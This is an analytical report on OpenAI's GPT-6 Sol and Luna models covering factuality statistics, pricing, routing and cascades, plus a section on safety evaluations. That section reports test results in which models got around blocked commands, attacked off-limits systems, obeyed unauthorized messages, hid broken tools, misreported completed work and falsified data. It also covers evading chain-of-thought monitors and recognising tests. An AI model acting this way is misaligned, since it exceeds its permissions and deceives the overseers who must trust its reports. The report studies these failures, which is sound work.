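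Both measures count whole responses, so a response with five errors counts the same as a response with one. OpenAI found that Sol and Luna make "substantially fewer factual errors" than the GPT-5.6 models they replaced, and repeat the flagged error less often. It plotted the rates in a chart but gave no percentages in the text. "Half" could describe a fall from 60% to 30% or from 6% to 3%.

Even the percentages wouldn't show how often Sol makes mistakes in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose conversations that were especially likely to produce errors. It warns that the error rates are much higher than in production.

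OpenAI's description leaves out three details that affect the result:

- **Web search.** A model that can search may look up a fact it doesn't remember. With search on, the test measures research as well as memory.
- **Effort.** OpenAI found the largest improvements at very low reasoning settings. The reported claim about Sol has no effort level attached, so customers who run Sol at max may see a smaller gain.
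- **The grader.** OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model checked the responses.

An unreliable grader could make Sol's improvement look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose the old model makes mistakes in 20% of responses and the new one in 10%, but the grader also marks a tenth of all correct responses as mistaken. The measured rates would be 28% and 19%, so a true halving would look like a fall of about a third. The grader would exaggerate the improvement if it was more lenient with Sol, for example because Sol's writing style led it to overlook errors.

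It is also unclear which version of GPT-5.6 Sol OpenAI used for comparison. OpenAI released an updated version for Chat in ChatGPT in August, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. The Astra system card says only that results for earlier models may come from later versions of those models. If OpenAI used the August version, the result doesn't directly measure what changed for Codex users.

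### Four ways to count failures

The rates of mistakes, hallucinations and inaccuracy can change independently, although people often use the three terms interchangeably. Suppose three models each get 100 questions and can decline to answer when they don't know.

| | Old model | New model that knows more | New model that declines more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 20 | 20 |
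| Declined | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Mistake rate: wrong answers out of all questions | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Accuracy: correct answers out of all questions | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers out of those not answered correctly | 67% | 67% | 33% |

Both new models make half as many mistakes as the old one, and a company could truthfully advertise either that way. One answers far more questions correctly, but when it lacks an answer it is as likely to make one up as the old model was. The other makes fewer mistakes only because it declines more often when it lacks an answer, and it is no more accurate than the old model.

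The table uses Artificial Analysis' definition of the hallucination rate. OpenAI's "response-level hallucination rate" is the share of responses with any error, which is a mistake rate in the table's terms. OpenAI's figures therefore aren't comparable with Artificial Analysis' percentages.

The factuality result gives little indication of how often Sol will complete a job, because an agent can fail to finish a spreadsheet without stating anything false, or finish it and misstate a date in the covering note. OpenAI has a separate test for false claims about completed coding work.

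### Why shorter answers contain fewer mistakes

The size of an improvement also depends on whether a tester counts responses or individual claims. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for GPT-5 and earlier models, gives both measures. The share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim fell from 20.6% for GPT-4o to 11.6% for gpt-5-main, a drop of 44%. The share of individual claims that were incorrect fell from 12.9% to 9.6%, a drop of 26%.

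One reason for the difference is that gpt-5-main said less, which left fewer opportunities for error. It also made fewer correct claims per response, 5.9 compared with 6.8.

GPT-6 Sol also gives shorter answers than its predecessor, at least about health. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI reported that Sol's answers averaged 977 characters, 45% fewer than the 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score fell from 57.0 to 53.2, even after an adjustment for length that favours short answers. OpenAI attributed the drop to the shorter answers covering fewer of the details the test checks for.

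A simple calculation shows how much length could matter. Suppose every statement has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with 20 statements then has a 46% chance of containing at least one error:

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46

A response with 11 statements, 45% fewer than 20, has a 28% chance of containing at least one mistake. The share of responses with a mistake falls by 38%, although the individual statements are no more reliable.

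This may not have happened in the factuality evaluation, where the conversations cover other subjects and Sol's answers may be longer. Pogorelec reported that the new models' answers in technical and coding conversations are only slightly shorter and keep their substance. Shorter answers with fewer errors are also a benefit when the missing details weren't needed. But a count of errors per statement would show how much of Sol's improvement came from getting facts right and how much from stating fewer of them.

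### How the choice of conversations can favour a new model

A test made from one model's failures is harder for that model than for an equally reliable one. Suppose an old and a new model each make a mistake in 1,000 of the same 10,000 conversations, including 400 in which both fail. A tester then reruns both models on the 1,000 conversations in which the old model failed.

Models don't always give the same answer, so the old model gets 200 right on the second attempt and fails on 800. The new model fails on 400, which are the failures the two models share. It therefore appears to make half as many mistakes, although the models are equally reliable across the full 10,000.

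The effect is smaller if many of the conversations come from a third, earlier model. The next table assumes that both models fail on 40% of the conversations in which that model failed.

| Source of the test conversations | Old model's mistake rate | New model's mistake rate | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the old model | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| A quarter from the old model, the rest from an earlier one | 50% | 40% | 20% |
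| All from an earlier model | 40% | 40% | None |

The share of conversations that came from GPT-5.6 Sol therefore matters, but OpenAI says only that they came from "prior models". The dates suggest that the share was fairly small. OpenAI had less than two months to collect flagged conversations between GPT-5.6's public release and the publication of Astra's results on the test. For part of that time, ChatGPT still offered GPT-5.5 Instant, until the August versions of GPT-5.6 replaced it. Most of the conversations probably came from older models, in which case selection explains only part of the reported halving.

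Using older models' failures only partly removes the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol may make some of the same mistakes because it was trained on similar data, while GPT-6 Sol may no longer make them. GPT-6 Sol would then do better on the errors in the test than on errors that users of older models never encountered. The repeat rate is more susceptible to this problem than the other measure, because it counts only errors that an earlier model is known to have made.

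The claim that Sol approaches Astra's reliability is less vulnerable to this objection than the claim that Sol makes half as many mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published Astra's results on the day it launched the model, so the conversations in that test could not have come from Astra's public users. If OpenAI used the same conversations for Sol, neither model was tested on its own failures.

OpenAI could remove much of the doubt by publishing separate results for conversations from models older than GPT-5.6. If GPT-6 Sol still made half as many mistakes on those, GPT-5.6 Sol's own failures could not explain the difference.

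### Why the test is still useful

OpenAI's test uses real conversations, so it covers what people wanted to know, in their own words and with the context they gave, while most knowledge tests use questions that an examiner wrote. A user also noticed and reported each flagged error, so the test is a better guide to the mistakes that bother people in everyday use than a quiz about obscure facts.

Choosing difficult conversations also lets testers detect an improvement with fewer conversations, which helps because checking facts is slow. If a model errs in 5% of ordinary responses and its successor in 2.5%, a tester needs about 900 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If difficult conversations raise those rates to 50% and 25%, the tester needs about 55 per model.

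Users can flag only the errors they recognise. Someone may notice a wrong answer about a country's capital but probably won't notice one about an unfamiliar drug interaction. A model could therefore make far fewer noticeable errors while making almost as many that mislead people without their knowing. Some users will also have flagged correct statements.

The ChatGPT conversations in the test may also differ from the requests of Sol's first customers, who were mainly developers and people handing work to agents.

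### What a 60% hallucination rate means

Artificial Analysis measured a 60% hallucination rate for GPT-6 Sol at max effort on AA-Omniscience, its own knowledge test. That seems at first inconsistent with Sol approaching the reliability of OpenAI's flagship.

The version of AA-Omniscience that Artificial Analysis used from late October has 3,000 private questions. Models answer in their own words, without tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis scores accuracy and the hallucination rate separately and gives accuracy twice as much weight in its index, so a model can't earn full marks by declining every question.

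The 60% doesn't mean that Sol gets 60% of the questions wrong. It means that, of the questions Sol doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer to 60% and declines the rest. The share of all questions it gets wrong also depends on its accuracy:

mistake rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

If Sol answered 50% of the questions correctly, it would get 30% wrong and decline 20%. If it answered 70% correctly, it would get 18% wrong and decline 12%.

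Both results can be true because they measure different things. OpenAI compared two models on questions that ordinary users asked, and the models may have had web search. Artificial Analysis calculated an absolute rate for one model answering from memory, leaving out every question the model got right. A model can make half as many mistakes as its predecessor and still guess too often when it doesn't know the answer.

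GPT-6 Sol also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, and its hallucination rate on the Artificial Analysis test was well below the older model's. This is the best independent support for OpenAI's claim, because Artificial Analysis didn't build its questions from flagged ChatGPT conversations. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* (Schenck, 2026) reports that the trend continued with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a hallucination rate of 54% and made fewer factual errors than GPT-6 Sol.

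But greater caution alone could not have halved Sol's mistakes on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate could have been at most 100%, if it never declined a question. With accuracy unchanged, a fall from 100% to 60% would reduce mistakes by only 40%. To halve them, Sol would also have had to answer more questions correctly. If GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 50%, for example, Sol would have needed at least 58%.

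The 60% figure gives developers a reason not to rely on Sol's memory for obscure facts. When Sol doesn't know something, it is more likely to give a confident wrong answer than to admit ignorance. Giving it a search tool or documents to consult reduces how often it lacks the answer.

### Luna at a hundredth of the cost

OpenAI also claimed, based on the same evaluation, that at higher effort levels GPT-6 Luna matches GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* and Pogorelec.

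Token prices account for a factor of 40, because GPT-5.6 Sol's promotional rates for input, cached input and output were all 40 times Luna's. The remaining factor of 2.5 needed to reach 100 has to come from Luna using fewer tokens or taking more of its input from the cache.

Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol reads 3,000 tokens of conversation and writes 2,500 tokens, including its reasoning.

| | Input cost | Output cost | Total | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
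|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2,500 output tokens | 1.2 cents | 5 cents | 6.2 cents | |
| Luna, 2,500 output tokens | 0.03 cents | 0.125 cents | 0.155 cents | 40 times cheaper |
| Luna, 2,500 output tokens, all input cached | 0.003 cents | 0.125 cents | 0.128 cents | 48 times cheaper |
| Luna, 640 output tokens | 0.03 cents | 0.032 cents | 0.062 cents | 100 times cheaper |

Caching helps little here because most of the bill is for output. Even if Luna read its whole input from the cache and GPT-5.6 Sol read none, Luna would be only 48 times cheaper. Without caching, Luna would have to do the job with about a quarter of the output tokens.

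Part of that saving could come from shorter answers, since Luna's average answer on HealthBench was 29% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The rest would have to come mostly from shorter reasoning, which is surprising at first because raising Luna's effort makes it reason for longer.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI compared Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol at an expensive setting. Extra effort can more than double a model's cost for a small gain, as it did for GPT-5.5 on coding tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly as few mistakes at medium as at xhigh, comparing Luna with the xhigh setting could account for almost all of the missing factor. A customer who had been using GPT-5.6 Sol at medium would then cut costs by a factor closer to 40 than 100.

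OpenAI might instead have used GPT-5.6 Sol's higher original price. Luna's tokens are 50 to 60 times cheaper than that, so it would need only about half as many. But OpenAI calculated its advertised price cut from the promotional rate, and using a different baseline in the same announcement would be odd.

For most buyers, the difference between 40 and 100 hardly matters. In the example, it is worth less than a tenth of a cent per answer, while the saving over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 6 cents either way. It matters far more whether Luna matches GPT-5.6 Sol. If correcting a mistake costs $5, the saving disappears once Luna's error rate is 1.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

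A test has to be large to rule out a difference that small. With 1,000 conversations and two models that each fail on 40% of them, chance could easily produce a gap of four percentage points. The conversations may also favour Luna, since some may come from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. A small model is also likely to store fewer obscure facts than a large one, so a match on everyday questions may not hold for specialised ones. At these prices, a company can afford to run both models on a few thousand of its own questions, and it will spend most of the money on checking the answers.

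## Safety and alignment tests of the cheaper models

Sol's first customers mostly gave it tasks to carry out. An agent with access to files, email or payments can do damage without stating anything false, while a wrong fact in an answer does limited harm if someone checks it. When OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, it cited a better understanding of what users intend and a test of whether the model stays within its assigned task. OpenAI's other alignment tests cover honest reporting, such as whether an agent claims to have checked work that it didn't check.

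OpenAI said at launch that Sol and Luna share Astra's gains in alignment. OpenAI's tests mostly support this, since both models did better than their GPT-5.6 predecessors. But Sol still does worse than Astra at respecting warnings and ignoring instructions from outsiders.

### Staying within permission

OpenAI published the results in the September 22 appendix to Astra's system card. It slightly changed five of the tests after Astra's launch and reran them, so some figures for the older models differ from those of September 3. OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards that surround them in its products.

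| Failure measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a blocked command | 7.3% | 4.3% | 0% | 0% | Some attempts, none successful |
| Attacking an off-limits system | 59.6% | 19.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obeying unauthorized messages | 52% | – | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Hiding that search was unavailable | 77.8% | – | 1.6% | About 5% | – |

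The blocked-command test uses Auto-review, a second model in Codex that checks certain risky commands and can refuse them. Each trial starts just after a refusal. The agent passes if it stops or finds a safer way to do the job, and fails if it retries much the same command or exploits a flaw in the reviewer's setup. Nearly all GPT-5.6 failures were retries.

To test whether models would attack an off-limits system, OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must break into a designated target, and planted an easier target nearby that was outside the assignment. It designed the test after an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, in which earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved while working on difficult ExploitGym problems. GPT-5.6 Sol broke into the planted target in 53% of trials and solved the assigned problem in 0.3%. None of the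 GPT-6 models tried to break into the planted target.

In another test, an agent is given a browsing task without internet access and can find a message board where posts urge it to do things its user never approved, such as disclosing private information. In trials where the models found the board, Sol tried to communicate on it 26% of the time and Astra 27%, but only Sol went on to carry out an unauthorized action. Luna did neither, though it found the board in only 76% of trials, compared with at least 96% for the other models.

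Sol's weakest result probably comes from the test of warnings, in which an agent doing office work encounters an access-denied error or a content rule. On the September 3 version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. OpenAI charted the new models' rates and called Sol's improvement over its predecessor "modest" and Luna's much larger. If GPT-5.6 Sol's rate stayed near 64% on the updated version, a modest improvement would leave GPT-6 Sol far above Astra. OpenAI notes that most of these situations are low-stakes and that its safeguards would plausibly stop many of the workarounds. A company should still enforce its access rules in software, because Sol may try to get around an access error.

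OpenAI also tested Astra and the GPT-5.6 models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without instructions on when to ask for approval, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7% and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, which are included by default, the rates were 8.0%, 7.2% and 3.0%. The September appendix has no results on this test for GPT-6 Sol or Luna, although this is the test that most resembles the office work OpenAI sells them for.

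### Reporting honestly on the work

The coding test counts misleading statements in an agent's final message, such as reports of actions it never took or checks it never ran. At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly eight times GPT-6 Sol's, and GPT-5.6 Luna's was more than three times GPT-6 Luna's. As with the factuality results, these ratios don't show how common the problem still is. On September 3, OpenAI had reported a fourfold difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. It changed the test between the two reports, so GPT-6 Sol's larger ratio doesn't mean that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

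In the broken-search test, the model gets a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. A model fails if it doesn't mention this in its final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 77.8% of the time at max effort. OpenAI put that model's failure rate at nearly 16 times GPT-6 Sol's, so GPT-6 Sol failed about 5% of the time if both figures come from the same version of the test. GPT-6 Luna improved less, failing a little over a third as often as its predecessor.

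OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception that it includes in its own products. People who use Sol in Codex should therefore see fewer such failures than the tests suggest. Developers who call the models through the API write their own instructions, so their conditions may be closer to those of the tests.

### Why a 60% failure rate is not a rate of ordinary misconduct

OpenAI chose or built many of these tasks to provoke failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations occur. Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 jobs a month and the search tool is down during 20 of them. A model that fails to mention the outage 77.8% of the time would produce about 16 misleading reports, or 0.16% of all jobs, compared with one report for a model with a 5% failure rate.

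Provoked tests are still useful for comparing models, because every model gets the same provocation. They also reveal behavior too rare to study in normal traffic. OpenAI's deployment simulation shows how much data it would take to study such behavior without provoking it. OpenAI took past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had both versions of Sol write a new ending. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

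In 50,319 tasks, GPT-6 Sol received 42 flags at severity 3 or above, 36% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 66. With so few flags, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 57%. Astra received 34 flags in a similar set of 54,218 tasks. Its rate of 0.063% was lower than GPT-6 Sol's 0.083%, but chance could explain that gap.

Milder flags, at severity 1 or 2, fell by about a quarter, from 19.67% of tasks to 14.80%, a much smaller improvement than the eightfold fall in misleading coding reports. The measures cover different kinds of misconduct, but the contrast is a reason not to expect improvements in everyday work to be as large as those in tests designed to provoke misconduct. Flags in one category, exfiltration, in which an agent sends data somewhere it shouldn't, became more common.

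The zeros in the table are also compatible with a low failure rate. The GPT-5.6 models exploited a flaw in 0.3% of Auto-review trials, which implies that OpenAI ran at least about 290 trials on each. If it ran the same number on GPT-6 Sol, a true failure rate of 1% could still have produced no failures.

OpenAI ran most of these tests at max effort, which is another difference from everyday use. It measured the safety of its August versions of GPT-5.6 at the lowest reasoning settings, so that the results would reflect the vast majority of usage.

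### Whether the models knew they were being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. In the simulation, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.83% for Astra. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three models had mentioned this possibility, GPT-6 Sol still received 37% fewer severe flags. The remaining tasks may include some in which a model suspected a test but didn't write it down.

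The outside tests in the system card cover Astra, not Sol or Luna. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 trials when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, so the institute couldn't tell how far these results apply to real systems. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo didn't consider the low rate substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often wrote that it was being tested.

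Sol and Luna may have problems similar to Astra's because their training was similar, but their rates can't be inferred from Astra's. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of a later system card, Mowshowitz (2026) judged GPT-6 Astra "pretty misaligned" and expected such tests to become more misleading over time. The outside results somewhat support that criticism for Astra, but almost all the September evidence on Sol and Luna comes from OpenAI.

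Sol is, however, easier to monitor than Astra. Before answering, these models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct. A model that can control what it writes there is harder to supervise. OpenAI tested this control by asking the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as alternating upper- and lower-case letters. For chains of similar length, Sol complied in 23.2% of cases, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced (16.1%), but far less than Astra, the flagship (60.9%). Sol was also worse than Astra at evading monitors that read only the chain of thought. OpenAI did not include Luna in these tests.

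### How OpenAI classified the risks

Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by what they could do, either when directed by a criminal or when acting without permission. The framework covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to advance AI research. OpenAI compares each model with a High threshold and a more serious Critical one to decide which safeguards it needs.

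In cybersecurity, a High model can remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By the September launch, it had concluded that Astra met that level.

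| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | High | Critical |
| Biological and chemical | High | High | – |
| AI self-improvement | Below High | Below High | – |

Sol was clearly weaker than Astra in the cyber tests. On recently disclosed software flaws, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, Astra wrote a working attack for up to 31.5%, Sol for 5.5% and Luna for none. Sol scored 81.7% on an older public test, but OpenAI believes exposure to historical flaws may have inflated those results. On Sandbox Bench, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, while Sol, Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded against one. OpenAI found no clear improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol.

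The biological classification looks cautious. Sol and Luna each passed the High threshold on two of four tests, and Sol missed a third by less than a point. Sol stayed below the threshold on all four Critical tests. OpenAI didn't run those tests on Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test.

OpenAI gave Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors because the classifications hadn't changed. Those safeguards, which OpenAI had adapted to each GPT-5.6 model's capabilities, include training to refuse dangerous requests. They also include what OpenAI described in June as stronger protections against higher-risk activity, sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse. For Astra, OpenAI added a monitor that looks for misaligned behavior whenever customers' agents use tools, but it did not list that monitor among the safeguards for Sol and Luna.

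Refusals improved in biology but worsened in cybersecurity. Sol responded safely to 99.8% of the most serious biological prompts, up from 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused harmless biology questions slightly more often. In chat conversations about cybersecurity, the share of unsafe responses rose from 1.7% to 4.3% for Sol and from 1.4% to 4.9% for Luna. OpenAI called these regressions modest and relies on its other safeguards to catch what the models fail to refuse.

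### Does a lower price raise the risk of misuse?

A cheaper model gives an attacker more attempts for the same money. At OpenAI's launch prices, one Astra attempt costs as much as five Sol attempts if each uses the same number of tokens. On the recently disclosed flaws, five Sol attempts at different problems would produce 0.28 successes on average, compared with 0.32 for the single Astra attempt. Sol's price therefore almost makes up for its weaker ability in this example. Luna's doesn't, because extra attempts don't help if the model can't do the task at all. Repeated attempts at one problem would add less than attempts at different problems, since a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason.

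Low prices also widen access, and even ChatGPT's free users got Luna, which is easier to manipulate than the flagship, Astra. OpenAI tested the models on prompts designed to trick them into helping with severe biological harm. With the production safeguards removed, Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%, so Luna failed to refuse about 15 times as often as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3%, but that comparison favors the new models because OpenAI had generated the prompts to defeat older ones.

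OpenAI's main defense is that the models' own refusals are only one layer of protection. Classifiers check for dangerous content, and other protections target repeated misuse. Low prices encourage attackers to make thousands of attempts, but that gives OpenAI more chances to notice them. Attackers can also already use the cheap Chinese open-weight models that Axios mentioned in July, and OpenAI can't monitor people who run those models on their own computers. This argument is strong for Luna but weaker for tasks that Sol can do and the free alternatives can't.

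Lower prices help defenders too. A company can afford to have an agent check more of its code for flaws, and approved members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program can use Sol and Luna for authorized security work with fewer refusals. But defenders benefit only if they also fix the flaws, and lower prices don't reduce the time that takes.

The September release probably added little risk of serious cyberattacks. Sol was no better at hacking than its predecessor, and halving the price at most doubled the number of attempts an attacker could make on a given budget. The old price was unlikely to deter an attacker who expected to earn thousands of dollars from one break-in. The price cut matters more for abuse that earns little per attempt, such as mass-produced scam messages, which Luna is probably capable enough to write.

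### Later safety cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card dated October 7, covers updated versions of the two models. OpenAI again tested how the models handle blocked commands, warnings and broken search, and included a test called Blocker Deception. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* also lists an addendum for Luna dated October 29. The September figures apply to the models as first released, so developers will need the card that matches their version.

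OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, also has a section on Blocker Deception. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

In the same card, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity. The Sol tier had moved from High to Critical in eight weeks, with no change in input or output prices. GPT-6 Sol's weaker capability was a good reason not to worry much about its low price, but the Sol that OpenAI sells now is more capable. OpenAI responded with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, and the case for selling the model this cheaply depends much more on how well they work.

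## Dividing work among Luna, Sol and Astra

Astra costs a hundred times as much per token as Luna, so a company that uses it for everything overpays for easy jobs. Luna gives poor results on hard jobs, so most customers with varied work will do better with a mix of models. How much they save depends on how they decide which model does each job.

### Four ways to divide work

Suppose an insurer receives thousands of claims a day. Most are routine, but some involve disputed facts or unusual policies.

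Routing means choosing a model before the work starts. The insurer might follow a fixed rule, such as sending claims under $500 to Luna and the rest to Sol. It might instead use a program, called a router, that reads each claim and predicts which model can handle it. Routing is fast and cheap because each claim goes to only one model, but the router has to estimate how hard a claim is before any model has tried it.

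A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the job to a more expensive one if the result fails a check. Luna could extract the details of every claim, software could confirm that the sums add up and that the policy exists, and Sol could redo the claims that fail. The decision to use Sol is then based on an actual answer instead of a prediction, but hard claims require paying for two attempts, and the method depends on the quality of the check.

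The insurer can also use one model for every claim and raise its reasoning effort for the difficult ones. The insurer then pays for more tokens at the same price per token.

In delegation, a strong model manages a job and assigns parts of it to cheaper models. Suppose a disputed claim comes with ten documents of 20,000 tokens each. Having Astra read them all would cost $2.00. If Astra instead writes a 200-token instruction for each document, and Luna reads the documents and returns 500-token summaries, the total cost is about 17 cents. Astra's history also stays short, which makes each later step cheaper. However, Luna may leave out an important sentence, and Astra would have no way to notice because it never saw the document.

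### What OpenAI advises for each tier

OpenAI published *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) on October 2, three days after GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol as the middle tier. *OpenAI Publishes Model Guide for GPT-6 Family* (2026) reports that the guide describes the choice of model as an "intelligence/price tradeoff". IT之家's *如何用好GPT-6系列AI模型* (2026) also reports OpenAI's examples for Luna and its advice not to use the strongest model by default.

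| Model | Work OpenAI recommends it for |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Focused tasks at scale and repeated everyday work with a clear goal, such as extracting invoice fields, sorting requests and writing structured summaries |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Complex coding, research and computer use |
| GPT-6 Astra | The hardest reasoning |

GPT-6.1 Terra joined the range later that month, and OpenAI recommends it for visual reasoning, precise computer use and clear, natural writing.

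This rule divides work among the models by type. It is easy to apply to invoices but harder to apply to research, which could belong to Sol or Astra depending on the question. OpenAI therefore also tells developers to measure task success and response time on their own work.

OpenAI similarly says that everyday questions don't need the highest effort setting, and advises developers to raise effort for complex analysis, debugging or deep research.

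OpenAI recommends that prompts state the goal, the audience, the constraints and what counts as done, instead of a long list of steps. Eric Provencher, who works on developer experience at OpenAI, said that overly specific guidance can now make results worse. A clear definition of "done" also helps with dividing work among the models, because a cascade can check results against it.

### Whether OpenAI's products choose the model

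OpenAI tried automatic routing on a large scale with GPT-5 in August 2025. A router was meant to decide how best to answer each question, so that ChatGPT users would no longer need the long menu of models, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he hated. Zeff (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s model picker is back, and it’s complicated* that the menu was back within about a week. Users could choose Auto, Fast or Thinking. Paying users also got back GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had removed, according to Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again*.

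OpenAI then made automatic choice less prominent. In March 2026, it moved the feature into a settings menu as an option called "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, it gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider to set the effort themselves, and Free and Go users a Think button for harder questions.

OpenAI has since added GPT-6 Sol to Chat, where users still make most of the choices. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, GPT-6 Sol powers every level from Instant to Extra High, and Astra powers GPT-6 Pro. Plus and Pro subscribers who move the slider from Instant to Extra High therefore raise the effort of the same model, and they change models only if they choose GPT-6 Pro. On these plans, Instant doesn't switch to a higher level for a complex request, even if the user types "think harder". OpenAI says ChatGPT can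 still switch automatically for safety. Some business and school accounts have different rules for automatic switching.

In ChatGPT Work and Codex, users pick a model from a list or use a preset that combines a model with an effort level. In October, OpenAI changed one of these presets for some subscribers from GPT-6.1 Sol at Light to Terra at Medium (OpenAI, 2026). API customers name a model in their requests.

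The exception is Dots, personal assistants in ChatGPT that keep working while the user is away. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said in November that Dots would choose the model for each job and could switch models for different parts of a task (Sood, 2026, *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*). Astra and Terra were among the models available to them. Sottiaux also said that Terra would help OpenAI offer Dots to more people, which suggests cost was part of the reason. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so OpenAI keeps the savings when a Dot uses a cheaper model.

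### When a cascade saves money

Without caching, a job with 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.003 on Luna, $0.06 on Sol and $0.30 on Astra at GPT-6 launch prices.

A cascade from Luna to Sol always pays for Luna's attempt and the check. It pays for Sol only when Luna's answer fails. If *L* is the cost of Luna's attempt, *C* the cost of the check, *S* the cost of Sol's attempt and *p* Luna's success rate, and the check is always right, the average cost per job is

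*L* + *C* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

Sending every job straight to Sol costs *S*. The cascade is cheaper when

*p* > (*L* + *C*) / *S*

If the check is free, Luna has to succeed in only 0.003 / 0.06, or 5%, of jobs. If Sol does the checking, it reads 22,000 tokens (the job and Luna's answer) and writes a 200-token verdict. That costs $0.046 and raises the required success rate to 0.049 / 0.06, or about 82%.

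| How the cascade checks Luna's answer | Cost of the check | Success rate Luna needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software runs a test | About $0 | 5% |
| Luna reads the job and the answer | $0.0023 | 9% |
| Sol reads the answer and 1,000 tokens of the job | $0.008 | 18% |
| Sol reads the whole job and the answer | $0.046 | 82% |

The full check is expensive because the checker has to read everything Sol would read to do the job itself, and that reading accounts for two-thirds of Sol's cost. If Luna succeeds 90% of the time, the cascade saves 85% with a free check but only 8% with a full check by Sol.

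The result changes when the job is mostly writing. A job with 2,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $0.204 on Sol, but having Sol check Luna's work still costs only $0.046, so Luna needs to succeed in only 28% of jobs to break even. A full check by Sol also makes more sense when the next model in the cascade is Astra. For the original job, Luna would then need to succeed only 16% of the time.

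Caching doesn't make the expensive check worthwhile. Sol could cache the job's 20,000 tokens while checking and reuse them if it has to redo the work, but the extra charge for writing to the cache pays off only if Sol redoes more than about 28% of jobs. At that rate, the cascade already costs more than using Sol for everything.

Having Luna check its own work is cheap, but if it misread a contract the first time, it may well misread it the same way again. The best checks, such as running the code or comparing an invoice total with the sum of its lines, don't depend on a language model's judgment.

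### Adding the cost of an error

In practice, checks miss some errors, and those errors can cost far more than the tokens. Suppose Luna gets 80% of jobs right, Sol 90% and Astra 96%, and each model succeeds on every job that a weaker one can do. Suppose also that a free software check catches 80% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. In a cascade, only the first model's answer goes through the check.

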